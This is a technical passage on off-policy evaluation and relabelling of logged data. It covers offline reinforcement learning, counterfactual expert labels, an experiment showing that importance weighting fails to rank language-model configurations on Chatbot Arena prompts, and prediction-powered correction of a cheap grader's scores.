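Bounds can sometimes show which policy is better. If the logged actions were worth 0.75 to the candidate instead of 0.6, the lower bound would be 0.525, and the candidate would be better than the old policy whatever the unlogged action was worth. In the original case, the bounds are inconclusive, but they show that the candidate is better only if the unlogged action is worth more than 0.08/0.3, or about 0.27. If each outcome is a success or a failure, about 140 labelled trials of that action would estimate its value to within 0.07, which is roughly the distance between 0.2 and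 0.27.

### Restricting actions, extrapolating rewards, restricting policies

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to train a new policy on such a log. The most direct is to forbid unlogged actions and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In the example, the restricted candidate would be worth 0.60, so the self-normalised estimate is correct for it, but it is not the system the developer meant to release. Restriction rules out the best action whenever the old policy never took it. It also takes more computation, because the system has to run the old policy before every decision and, after several rounds of retraining, all the earlier policies too.

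Another remedy is to keep the unlogged actions and add a predicted reward $\hat r$ for each of them:

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[w_i\,Y_i+\sum_{a\in U(x_i)}\pi_1(a\mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)\Big].$$

The bias is then the average prediction error on unlogged actions, multiplied by how often the candidate takes them. In the example it is 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.15, the difference between 0.63 and 0.48. A cautious developer can set $\hat r$ to the lowest possible reward, so that any bias is downward. A regression may be more accurate, but the log contains no data to check its predictions for these actions.

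Sachdeva and colleagues recommend considering only policies whose support divergence is below a set limit. Support divergence is the share of a policy's choices that fall on unlogged actions, which is 30% in the example. The average weight and the support divergence add up to one in expectation, so a developer can estimate the divergence from the stored probabilities alone. The formal guarantee for this estimate is weak when the old policy took some actions very rarely. If the rarest logged action had a probability of 1%, the guarantee requires about 7.4 million records for a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence. This is a worst-case guarantee, and in the researchers' tests the estimate stabilized as the data grew.

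The researchers compared the remedies in two experiments. In the first, each action was a label for a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images in ten classes, and the reward was 1 for the correct label. The researchers took a briefly trained network that labelled 57% of test images correctly, sharpened its probabilities by varying amounts, and set every probability below 1% to zero. Restricting the policies gave an accuracy of 88.4% when 43% of the actions were unlogged and 84.7% when 81% were. (These figures must be accuracies, although the paper's caption labels them as error rates, because the selection method with full information has the highest ones.) In the second experiment, the researchers turned credit-card records into a choice among eight actions. The old policy's average reward was 0.71, and the restricted policy's was still 0.76 with 80% of the actions unlogged.

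Plain weighting and the ban on unlogged actions did poorly in both experiments. The doubly robust method did well on both data sets when its regression was good, but its accuracy fell substantially when the researchers withheld some input features from the regression. Restricting the policies uses no regression, so withholding the features did not affect that method.

A developer evaluating a finished candidate cannot replace it with one that stays closer to the log, but can use the limit to decide whether to rely on the log. If the average weight shows that more than a preset share of the candidate's behaviour is unlogged, the developer collects labels for that behaviour or reports bounds.

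### Extrapolation error in offline reinforcement learning

Guesses about unlogged actions do more damage when decisions follow one another. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed store of past decisions without trying anything itself. Many methods learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They repeatedly move the estimate towards

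$$r+\gamma\,Q\big(s',\pi(s')\big),$$

where $r$ is the stored reward, $s'$ is the stored next state, $\pi(s')$ is the action that the new policy would take there, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The log contains $s'$ but perhaps no record of anyone taking $\pi(s')$ in it. The value of that action is then a guess, and the update copies the guess into the value of the previous action, and from there into the one before.

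Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the result extrapolation error. They attribute it to missing records, logged next states that don't represent the real environment, and training that concentrates on what the old policy did most often. Reweighting the records can correct the last problem but can't make up for missing data.

They demonstrated the problem on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with three datasets of up to a million steps each. One came from a training run with a lot of random exploration and one from a trained expert. For the third, two agents learned at the same time from the same records, but only one controlled the robot. In all three cases, the agent that learned purely from records did much worse than the agent that had acted. In the third case, the gap was large in every trial, even though both agents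 had learned from the same records. With the expert's data, the agent that learned from records soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken, because it overestimated their value.

When an agent that can act overrates an action, it tries the action, and the worse-than-expected result enters the data. An agent trained only on a log never receives that correction, and neither did the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore restrict the agent to actions like those in the log. One network proposes actions that resemble the logged ones, another adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. For environments with finitely many states and no randomness, they prove that a simple version of this method does at least as well as the old policy from any state in the log.

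A grader that scores a single replayed reply does not build on its earlier estimates, so its errors don't accumulate in this way. Errors could accumulate if a developer trained a value function to predict how whole conversations turn out.

### Learned rewards for stored robot episodes

Instead of restricting the new policy, a developer can relabel the stored records under constraints. Older designs show which constraints matter. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) applies a method called ORIL to a small number of expert demonstrations and thousands of simulated robot episodes without rewards. ORIL trains a reward model to distinguish the demonstrations from the other episodes, uses it to assign a reward to every stored step, and then trains a policy on the relabelled data.

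With so few demonstrations, the reward model could achieve a perfect training score by memorising them and giving zero to everything else. To prevent this, Żołna and colleagues altered the images during training and included only half of the unlabelled episodes. The trained model then scored every episode, but only half of the unlabelled ones were new to it, so the split limits memorisation without removing it. A stricter method would train a second reward model on the other half and use each model to score only the episodes it was not trained on.

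The unlabelled episodes also include successes, and a reward model that learns to treat them all as failures will give good behaviour low rewards. One version of ORIL corrects for this by estimating the loss on true failures from the demonstrations and the unlabelled episodes together. Another version stops the reward model from using an episode's first ten observations to distinguish demonstrations from unlabelled episodes. The robot hasn't yet done anything meaningful by then, so a model that can distinguish them is relying on where the recording came from. A grader of language model replies can go wrong in a similar way if it learns to identify which model wrote a reply.

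The simulator computed the true reward, so the researchers could measure how much the relabelling helped. Each of the four robot-arm tasks had 8,000 episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. The table gives the average return on two of the tasks.

| Training data for the policy | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only, copied | 181 | 129 |
| All episodes; 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
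| Learned rewards with altered images and split data | 173 | 232 |
| The same, with the correction for hidden successes | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

The second row shows roughly what a reward model would do if it had memorised its training data. On the sliding task, learned rewards tripled that row's return, but they beat plain copying only after the correction for hidden successes, and their return was still 31% below that of true rewards. The comparison changes several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of splitting the data.

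Żołna and colleagues also doubled the stored data for four other tasks by adding episodes from poor policies. ORIL's return changed little or improved on two of the tasks and fell by 13% and 27% on the other two. So even with learned labels, ORIL's return could still depend on which records it received.

### Choosing which records to relabel

Correct labels can also do harm if they are applied to the wrong records. In *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated walking robot to run forwards, run backwards and jump. They had 5,000 steps of expert jumping and about 141,000 steps of mostly mediocre running. Because they knew the reward function for each task, they could calculate the exact jumping reward for each running step and add those steps to the jumping data.

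This cut the jumping score from 1,575 to 885. Offline methods usually keep a policy close to the data, and most of the jumping data now showed a robot running. The KL divergence between the best jumping policy and the data rose from 3.1 to 27.5.

Conservative data sharing admits a record from another task only if its estimated value for the new task is high enough. The estimate $\hat Q$ includes a penalty for actions that the data do not support. A record with state $s$ and action $a$ enters the data for task $i$ if

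$$\hat Q(s,a,i)\ \ge\ P_k\big\{\hat Q(s',a',i):(s',a')\in D_i\big\},$$

where $D_i$ is the task's original data and $P_k$ is a chosen percentile of the values in it. With this rule the jumping score was 1,418, and the average over the three tasks was 1,014, compared with 927 without sharing and 781 with unrestricted sharing. On four tasks with doors and drawers, the average success rate was 70%, against 33% without sharing and 59% with unrestricted sharing.

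Yu and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, which admits a record only if it brings the data closer to the policy. It gave the best average on the walking tasks. But too strict a rule can leave too little data to learn from, and this one reached only 49% on the door and drawer tasks and solved almost nothing in three of four maze settings.

The admission rule suits training but not evaluation. If an evaluator kept only the stored replies with high estimated value and averaged their scores, this selection would inflate the result, as it does in best-of-16 sampling. For evaluation, the rule should depend on the prompt or on how the record was collected, not on the reply's score.

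### Giving unlabelled records a reward of zero

The 2021 method needs the true reward function. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement by giving every unlabelled record the lowest possible reward, zero. They trained on 10,000 labelled steps of the hopping robot together with about a million unlabelled ones, and compared the result with that of training on the labelled steps alone.

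| Labelled data | Unlabelled data | Labelled only | Zero labels | Zero labels and the 2021 admission rule | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| Expert | Mediocre | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| Mediocre | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| Random | Mediocre | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |

Using zeros as labels helped in five of the seven combinations tested. The last column shows that the two failures had different causes. In the second row, true labels did just as badly as zeros, so the damage came from adding mediocre records to expert ones. True labels would have helped in the third row, so the zeros caused the damage there. The admission rule improved results in both cases.

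Replacing missing labels with zeros works best when the labelled records are a random sample of the whole store. If one record in ten has a label, the zeros shrink the average reward of every action to about a tenth, and the ranking of the actions stays the same.

A reward model trained on the few available labels often did worse than assigning zero rewards to the unlabelled data. On the hopping robot with expert labels, it scored 67.6 with random unlabelled data and 51.7 with mediocre data, both below the 77.1 from ignoring the unlabelled data. Yu and colleagues explain that a reward model overrates some actions and underrates others, and training steers the policy towards the overrated ones, whereas a zero can only understate a reward. On a door-closing task, however, learned rewards led to success in 99% of attempts, compared with 12% for zeros. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through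 Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still applies an estimated reward function to its unlabelled records.

Replacing missing labels with zeros can help in training, but it can also distort a comparison of averages. Suppose experts would approve 60% of the replies from each of two models, and the developer has labels for 90% of the old model's replies and 70% of the candidate's. If the developer counts the unlabeled replies as zeros, the old model scores 54% and the candidate 42%, and the whole difference comes from the missing labels.

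### Expert labels for actions not taken

A developer who needs an estimate, not just a better policy, can ask experts about the actions that the log lacks. *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation* (Tang and Wiens, 2023) describes a medical use of this approach, in which a clinician looks at the record of a patient who received one treatment and judges what would have happened under another.

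Adding these judgements to the log as extra records can bias the estimate, even when the judgements are correct. Tang and Wiens show this with a small example. Two kinds of patient are equally common. Patients of the first kind always recover and patients of the second kind never do, whatever the treatment, so every policy has a value of 0.5. The log contains one patient of each kind, both on the same treatment. An expert correctly states that the first patient would also have recovered on the other treatment. Adding that statement to the log as a third record raises the estimate to 2/3, because the first patient is now counted twice.

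The same thing would happen if a developer collected extra labels mainly for difficult prompts and pooled them with the rest. The average would then cover a harder mix of prompts than users send.

The remedy is to give each original record a total weight of one and divide it among the observed outcome and the expert's judgements. For record $i$, let $v_i^a$ be the share of the weight that goes to action $a$, with the shares adding up to one. Let $y_i^a$ be the observed outcome for the action taken and the expert's judgement for any other. The estimate is

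$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_a v_i^a\,\frac{\pi_1(a\mid x_i)}{\pi_+(a\mid x_i)}\,y_i^a,$$

where $\pi_+(a\mid x)$ is the average share that action $a$ receives in situation $x$. It takes the place of the old policy's probability and is above zero for any action that experts have judged. In the example, the first patient's record splits into two halves worth 1 each and the second patient's stays whole at 0, which gives the correct 0.5.

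This removes the error from double counting but not the experts' own errors. If an action appears only in their judgements, their average error on it enters the estimate multiplied by how often the candidate takes that action. In the earlier example, where the candidate takes an unlogged action 30% of the time, experts who overrated that action by 0.1 would raise the estimate from 0.48 to 0.51 and make a small loss look like a gain.

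Tang and Wiens tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis. They created 50 logs of 1,000 patients each and estimated the value of several new treatment policies. Because the decisions come in sequence, each judgement of an alternative treatment has to cover everything that follows it.

| Use of the judgements | Typical error | Rank correlation with true values | Correct verdicts on whether the new policy beats the old |
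|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 0.60 | 76.5% |
| Pooled as extra records | 0.128 | 0.09 | 50.0% |
| Divided weights, perfect judgements | 0.013 | 0.995 | 95.7% |
| Divided weights, experts assume the old policy continues | 0.070 | 0.96 | 86.8% |
| The same, with a correction for that assumption | 0.028 | 0.98 | 90.1% |

Pooling perfect judgements was worse than having no judgements, and the verdicts were no better than chance. The fourth row is more realistic than the third, because clinicians are likely to imagine that care will continue as usual after the one changed treatment. Adding random noise to the judgements did little harm.

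No clinicians took part, and every judgement came from the simulator, so the results show how to use good judgements but not whether people can supply them. The simulator also supplied a judgement for every alternative at every step, which would be expensive with real experts. When some judgements were missing, predicting them with a model improved the estimates. Tang and Wiens recommend the method only for policies that have already passed every check on the stored data.

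### Rules for relabelling stored conversations

ORIL and both data-sharing methods train policies, while Tang and Wiens evaluate them. Together, these three lines of work suggest how a developer could relabel stored conversations without creating a false gain, although no single design follows all the rules below. The table separates the rules that developers of language models have documented from those based on the older settings.

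| Rule | Basis in older settings | Language model logs, 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the rubric and the choice of records before seeing results | Yu and colleagues set an explicit admission rule and a constant label | Documented for the rubric: Williams and colleagues froze their graders' instructions before forecasting |
| Use the same grader for both models | ORIL applies one reward model to every episode | Documented: Williams and colleagues ran the same graders on forecasts and on real traffic |
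| Hide which model wrote a reply | Tang and Wiens note that annotators need not know the policy under evaluation | Inferred |
| Use a cautious value where coverage is missing | Lowest-reward extrapolation and zero labels | Inferred |
| Report the excluded share | Support divergence and the average weight | Partly documented: Williams and colleagues list the kinds of traffic they left out |

Hiding the model's identity has the least experimental support. Tang and Wiens argue that it reduces confirmation bias, but they had no human annotators to test this. Removing the model's name may also not be enough with text, since a labeller may recognise a model's style. Mixing the two models' replies in random order would at least prevent labellers from knowing in advance which batch is supposed to be better.

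The cautious value for a missing label depends on the claim. A developer who claims that a candidate is more helpful should give its missing labels the lowest value, and one who claims that it is safer should count its unlabelled replies as unsafe. Giving both models the same low value can still put the wrong model ahead. Suppose experts approve 50% of the old model's labelled replies and 55% of the candidate's, and 10% of each model's labels are missing. With zeros for both, the candidate leads 49.5% to 45%. But if all the old model's unlabelled replies were good and all the candidate's were bad, the old model would lead 55% to 49.5%.

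Evaluators have to report the share of excluded replies separately for each model, along with the reasons for exclusion. For example, a grader that fails to score long replies will exclude more replies from a candidate model that writes longer ones. Two evaluations that each exclude 10% of replies overall can differ greatly in what they establish, depending on whether the missing replies are spread evenly or come mostly from the candidate's new behaviour.

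## The Chatbot Arena experiment: why reweighting old replies failed

A developer can list the actions a policy never took when it has only eight to choose from, but a language model's action is a whole reply, and nearly every stored reply is unique. Landesberg and Narayan tested whether reweighting can work under those conditions. They drew 5,000 opening messages in English from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models, and had five model configurations answer each one. The old model was Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, instructed to be a helpful assistant.

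The first of the four candidates, the clone, was the same 70B model with the same instruction and a different random seed. The second was the larger Llama 3.1 405B. The third was the 70B model, instructed to imagine parallel universes and choose the reply that would most improve the user's life. The fourth was the 70B model, instructed to confuse and mislead the user.

GPT-5 rated all roughly 25,000 replies from 0 to 100, and these ratings, rescaled to 0–1, served as target labels. The grader was GPT-4.1 nano, which followed the same rating instructions at about a sixteenth of the cost. The researchers dropped 39 messages because token probabilities were missing or failed their checks, which left 4,961. They ran 13 estimators with five shares of labelled records (5% to 100%), five sample sizes (500 to about 5,000) and 50 random seeds, for a total of 16,250 runs. Because GPT-5 had also rated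 the candidates' own replies, they could compare every estimate with the candidate's actual average rating.

| Estimator | Needs new replies from the candidate | Pairs in the right order | Best configuration identified | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised weighting, raw weights | No | 38.3% | 8.7% | 0.160 |
| Weighting, stabilised weights | No | 47.1% | 19.0% | 0.025 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | Yes | 78.3% | 46.3% | 0.046 |
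| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | Yes | 90.9% | 81.0% | 0.022 |
| Grader's scores, uncorrected | Yes | 90.9% | 79.6% | 0.083 |
| Grader's scores, calibrated with reply length | Yes | 94.4% | 89.5% | 0.026 |

Neither form of weighting beat guessing, which would put half the pairs in the right order. Four of the ten pairs include the misleading configuration, so an estimator that always ranked it last and guessed the rest would score about 70%. The weighting methods therefore could not reliably identify even a model instructed to mislead people. A cheap grader's uncorrected scores on new replies ordered 91% of the pairs correctly. The doubly robust estimator used both the new replies and the weighted log but did no better than the calibrated grader alone.

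### Weights for whole replies

Calculating a stored reply's probability token by token, as described earlier, is called teacher forcing. The logarithm of the importance weight is a sum over the reply's $T$ tokens, where $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before token $t$:

$$\log w=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log\pi_1(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})-\log\pi_0(a_t\mid x,a_{<t})\Big].$$

Differences between the models and errors in the calculation both accumulate in this sum. According to *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models with older data, the variance of the weight grows exponentially with reply length. As a simplified model, suppose a reply has $T$ tokens, the terms of the sum are independent with standard deviation $s$, and the sum is roughly normal. The effective sample size is then about $e^{-Ts^2}$ times the number of records. With $s=0.13$, that is 71% of the records for replies of 20 tokens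 and 0.6% for replies of 300 tokens.

For the three candidates that differed from the old model, the raw effective sample size was between 0.4% and 0.7%, so the 4,961 records were equivalent to about 20 to 35 equally weighted records. The weights for the larger Llama model spanned 130 orders of magnitude.

The clone shows how much of this came from faulty probabilities. Each of its weights is the ratio of two calculations of the same quantity, so every weight should equal one and the effective sample size should be 100%, but it was 26%. In the simplified model, random disagreement of about 7% per token is enough to cause a drop that large in 300-token replies. Landesberg and Narayan suspect mismatched tokenisation, rounding and inconsistent results from the commercial service that ran the models. *PipelineRL* (2025) describes a related problem in training, where the software that generates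 replies can differ from the software that updates the model in implementation or numerical precision. Many developers could not calculate the weights at all, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not offer teacher forcing for their chat models at the time of the study.

Researchers who train models on slightly outdated replies use several workarounds. Some use a separate ratio for each token, which *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) calls reliable as long as the two models stay close enough. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps one weight per reply, on the grounds that the reward belongs to the whole reply, but computes it as the geometric mean of the token ratios. Others cap extreme weights, and *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) notes that this introduces bias.

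These methods suit training because the old model is usually only a few updates behind, and an inexact update can still be useful. But an evaluation has to get the average right. The 300-token reply from the earlier example has a weight of about 380, but the geometric mean of its per-token ratios is 1.02. Weights that close to one keep the estimate near the old model's average, regardless of how the candidate behaves.

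### Stabilised weights

Landesberg and Narayan's stabilisation method replaces each reply's raw weight with one that depends only on the grader's score. They fit two step functions, one that can only rise with the score and one that can only fall, and may also include a constant weight of one. They then mix these options to minimise the variance of the weighted scores. If the mixed weights still vary by more than a set limit, they pull all of them towards one.

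| Candidate | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Target-typicality coverage | Efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Parallel-universe instruction | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Misleading instruction | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

The researchers expected weighting to work with effective sample sizes this large, and they call the 47% result their main surprise. They attribute it to poor coverage, which the last two columns measure. A simpler explanation is that stabilised weights make every candidate look like the old model, though this is an inference from the method and not a finding of the study.

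Suppose the weights average one. The reweighted average then differs from the old model's plain average by the covariance between weights and scores, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. The variance of the weights is $n/\text{ESS}-1$, so if the scores have standard deviation $s_R$,

$$\big|\hat V_{w}-\bar R\big|\;\le\; s_R\sqrt{\frac{n}{\text{ESS}}-1}.$$

If $s_R$ is 0.2, weights with an effective sample size of 84.6% can move the estimate by at most 0.085. Landesberg and Narayan put the misleading configuration at about 0.48 and the others at about 0.75, a gap of 0.27. The weights could produce a gap that large only if the effective sample size were 35% or less. The default limit on the weights' variance is one, which by itself guarantees an effective sample size of at least 50% for any candidate, however different it is from the old model.

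The errors in the first table fit this explanation. Stabilisation reduced the typical error by 84%, to about the level of the calibrated grader, but the ranking stayed at chance. The error figure leaves out the misleading configuration, and the other candidates' averages were all fairly close to the old model's. An estimator that returned the old model's average for every candidate would therefore have had a small error, but it could not have ranked them. The uncorrected grader had three times the error but ranked well, because overrating every model by a similar amount does not change their order.

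### A lower limit on the error

Landesberg and Narayan derive a limit on how precise weighting can be, even with perfect probabilities. Let $\mathcal T$ be a set of prompts and replies typical of the candidate, with probability $\alpha$ under the candidate and $\beta$ under the old model. Suppose that repeated labels for the same reply in this set have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$. The variance of one weighted outcome then satisfies

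$$\operatorname{Var}_0(wY)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_0\big[w^2\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,a)\big]\;\ge\;\sigma^2\,\mathbb E_0\big[w^2\mathbf 1_{\mathcal T}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma^2\alpha^2}{\beta}.$$

The first step keeps only the noise in the labels and drops the variation between replies. The second drops everything outside $\mathcal T$. For the last step, the old model's replies in $\mathcal T$ must have an average weight of $\alpha/\beta$ to represent the candidate, and the average of the squared weights is at least the square of that average. Unequal weights within the set add a further factor, which the researchers write with the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the weights there are equal. With $n$ records, the standard error is at least

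$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

Target-typicality coverage is an estimate of $\beta$. The researchers calculate each reply's surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of its probability under the candidate, averaged per token. They set a threshold that 90% of the candidate's own replies fall below, so $\alpha$ is 0.9. The coverage is the share of the old model's replies that fall below the same threshold.

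With label noise of 0.2, 5,000 records and equal weights within the set, the standard error is at least 0.2 × 0.9 / √4,000, or about 0.003, if the old model's share is 0.8. If the share is 0.01, the standard error is at least 0.2 × 0.9 / √50, or about 0.025. The developer can reliably detect a difference between two such estimates only if it is about four standard errors or more, which means at least about 0.01 in the first case and 0.10 in the second.

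### How much coverage explains

The efficiency factor in the table is the multiple by which coverage and unequal weights together inflate the standard error. It was largest for the parallel-universe candidate, even though its coverage was more than twice that of the larger model. The coverage part, $\alpha/\sqrt\beta$, is 1.3 for the parallel-universe candidate and 2.1 for the larger model. If the factor is the product in the formula, unequal weights multiply the standard error by about another 47 and 12, respectively.

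A multiple of 47 among the roughly 2,450 stored replies in the set means that about one reply carried nearly all the weight. This is likely because both configurations run the same 70B model. Many of the old replies therefore have ordinary token probabilities under the candidate, but small differences per token add up to enormous ones over a whole reply. Coverage based on average surprisal doesn't capture this accumulation.

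Low coverage alone therefore explains little of the failure. With label noise of 0.2 and 5,000 records, the measured coverage values imply minimum standard errors of only 0.004 to 0.006 for the three changed candidates, far too small to hide a gap of 0.27. The unequal weights caused the failure, and they were already visible in the raw effective sample sizes. The effective sample sizes calculated after stabilisation were misleading because they described weights that no longer represented the candidates. Raw effective sample size can miss a coverage gap, as in the earlier case of a candidate that writes half its replies in a new format, but that did not happen here.

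The formula also does little to explain why the weighted estimator failed. It depends on noise between repeated labels for the same reply, but the estimator averaged calibrated scores from a grader set to give the same answer each time. With almost no such noise, the formula's lower limit is close to zero, and the real error comes from variation between replies, which the derivation leaves out. The researchers did not have GPT-5 rate any reply twice, so the noise in the target labels is also unknown.

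Landesberg and Narayan recommend relying on logged data only when coverage is at least 70%, a threshold meant for detecting differences of 0.02 with about 5,000 records. With label noise of 0.2, the coverage part of the formula would give a threshold of about 25%. The benchmark cannot show where the threshold should be, because no candidate had coverage between 49% and 80%. The coverage measure also seems to be off by about ten points, since a perfect clone should have 90% coverage by definition and the one in the benchmark had 79.6%.

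A simulation with exact probabilities gives stronger evidence that length alone can make weighting fail. It used sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000. When the difference between the models was medium or large, coverage fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400, and the weighted estimate's error rose from about 0.02 to about 0.5. Scoring new sequences from the candidate kept the error near 0.01 at every length.

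In that simulation, however, the outcome depended only on the first token. A developer who knew this could have kept the estimate accurate by weighting each record using only that token's probabilities. The log contained the necessary information, but the whole-sequence weights obscured it by including hundreds of irrelevant ratios. For real replies, nobody knows in advance which features determine the label.

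The target labels came from GPT-5 rather than from people. GPT-5 and the calibrated grader followed the same instructions and may share preferences that people do not have, so the grader's 94% could be too optimistic. The source of the labels matters less for the failure of reweighting, because the raw weights do not depend on the labels.

### Matching replies by meaning

*OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), a later study that used human votes, also found that ordinary importance weighting failed. It estimated how often people would prefer a candidate's reply to an opponent's, using labelled replies from other models. On Chatbot Arena data, importance weighting was off by 0.41 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, on a scale from 0 to 1. This supports the Arena result but does not replicate it, because the researchers had no token probabilities and instead estimated the weights with a classifier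 trained to distinguish the two sources of replies.

Their own method compares replies by meaning. It converts each prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It chooses weights for the old, labelled replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to a sample of new replies from the candidate. It measures closeness by optimal transport distance, the smallest total distance needed to move one set of points onto the other. The estimate is the graders' average score on the new replies plus the weighted average residual on the old ones. This is the same form as the doubly robust estimator, with different weights.

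This reduced the error on the Arena data to between 0.01 and 0.05, compared with 0.07 to 0.13 for the doubly robust estimator with classifier weights. The text representation may matter as much as the transport step. When Xiang and colleagues replaced the embeddings with word counts, the doubly robust estimator did as well or better in two of four comparisons.

The method still needs new replies from the candidate, so the log alone is not enough. Xiang and colleagues also tested the new weights without graders on RewardBench 2, a collection of model replies with preference labels. With 1,600 labelled replies, the error was 0.26, the same as for ordinary importance weighting. The graders alone had an error of 0.26 or 0.30, depending on how the researchers combined the graders' verdicts. Using graders and weights together reduced the error to about 0.07. These results varied a lot across the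 ten repetitions.

The weights help only if replies with similar embeddings have similar grader errors. This might not hold for the earlier safety classifier, which caught 80% of unsafe replies in familiar wording and 20% in new wording. If the embeddings place the two wordings close together, the method will correct the new replies with residuals from the old ones and miss most of the difference.

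### Where reweighting can still work

Landesberg and Narayan think reweighting may still be usable for short outputs, nearly identical models and choices among a few tools. The case for short outputs is clearest, because differences accumulate over fewer tokens. In their simulation, the candidate that changed least also kept its coverage above 70% for sequences longer than 100 tokens.

The argument for reweighting between nearly identical models depends on accurate probabilities, which this experiment did not have. The researchers' default checks require an effective sample size of at least 30% and weights with finite variance. The clone's raw weights met neither requirement, even though the clone was identical to the old model. A developer can run the same check before any evaluation by calculating the old model's weights against itself. If they are not all close to one, the weights for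 a real candidate will be unreliable too.

Five tools make up a small set of actions, like those in the previous section. The developer needs only the probability that each model picks each tool, and can see from the log whether any tool is missing. The estimate then covers only the choice of tool. If the candidate also writes different search queries, the stored outcomes still reflect the old model's queries, and the weights will not correct for that.

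## Correcting a grader with held-out labels

In the Arena experiment, the cheap grader's scores on new replies put 91% of the model pairs in the right order, but they misstated the models' average quality by about 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer can correct this kind of error by collecting target labels for a small random share of the replies. Landesberg and Narayan describe a procedure with five steps:

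1. Have the candidate answer a sample of prompts, and have the grader score every reply.
2. Pick a small share of the replies at random, typically 5% to 25%, and collect target labels for them.
3. Calibrate the grader by fitting a curve that turns its scores into predicted labels.
4. Average the calibrated scores over all replies, then add the average residual of the labelled ones.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on many random resamples of the data to find out how much the estimate varies.

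The calibration curve is a step function that never decreases as the grader's score rises. If replies scored 0.9 have labels averaging 0.75, the curve maps 0.9 to 0.75. A second version combines the score with the reply's length before fitting the curve, because graders often score long replies higher regardless of quality. In the benchmark, including length raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 91.8% to 94.4%, but it also raised the typical error from 0.022 to 0.026.

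Let $S_i$ be the grader's raw score for reply $i$, $\hat f$ the calibration curve and $L$ the set of $m$ labelled replies among the $n$ replies in total. The estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(S_i)+\frac1m\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i-\hat f^{(-i)}(S_i)\big),$$

where $\hat f^{(-i)}$ is a curve fitted without reply $i$. The first term would be enough if the curve were right on average. The second term estimates how far off it is and adds the difference back. If the labelled replies come from the candidate itself, this is the doubly robust estimator with every importance weight equal to one.

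### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gives the general form of this method, developed for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine predictions. The method takes any prediction rule $f$ fitted without the labelled data, averages its predictions over a large unlabelled sample, and subtracts its average error on the labelled sample. For averages, survey statisticians already knew this as the difference estimator. The estimate is unbiased however bad the predictions are, so a developer could use the grader's raw scores, but calibrating them helps by making the errors smaller, which narrows the confidence interval.

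With $m$ labelled replies and $n$ separate unlabelled ones, the 95% interval is

$$\hat V\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{m}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{n}},$$

where $\sigma_{Y-f}$ is the standard deviation of the residuals and $\sigma_f$ that of the predictions. Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of 0.25, the calibrated scores 0.20 and the residuals 0.15. Averaging 500 labels alone gives a margin of ±0.022. Adding 10,000 graded replies reduces it to ±0.014, which would otherwise take about 1,300 labels. To compare two models, the developer corrects each one and subtracts. With 500 labels for each model, the margin for the difference is ±0.019, so even 1,000 labels cannot confirm a gain of one percentage point.

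If the grader's errors vary more than the labels do, using its scores gives a wider confidence interval than ignoring them. *PPI++* (2023) therefore adds a multiplier, chosen from the data, that moves the estimate between the plain average of the labels and the full correction. For a useless grader, the best multiplier is zero, which gives the plain average.

### Intervals and rankings in the Arena experiment

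Landesberg and Narayan first computed ordinary 95% intervals from the raw grader scores. In 50 repetitions with different random seeds, none of these intervals contained the true average. The intervals accounted only for random sampling error, which has a standard error of about 0.005 with 1,000 replies. They therefore extended only about 0.01 to either side of estimates that were typically off by 0.083.

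Calibration reduced the typical error by 72%, to 0.023, but intervals computed as if the curve were exact contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time. Refitting the curve with one group of labels left out at a time, and including the resulting variation in the intervals, raised this to between 70% and 89%. The full procedure, with the residual correction and 2,000 resamples, reached about 95%. Most of the uncertainty came from the curve, which accounted for about 90% of the variance with 1,000 replies and 50 labels.

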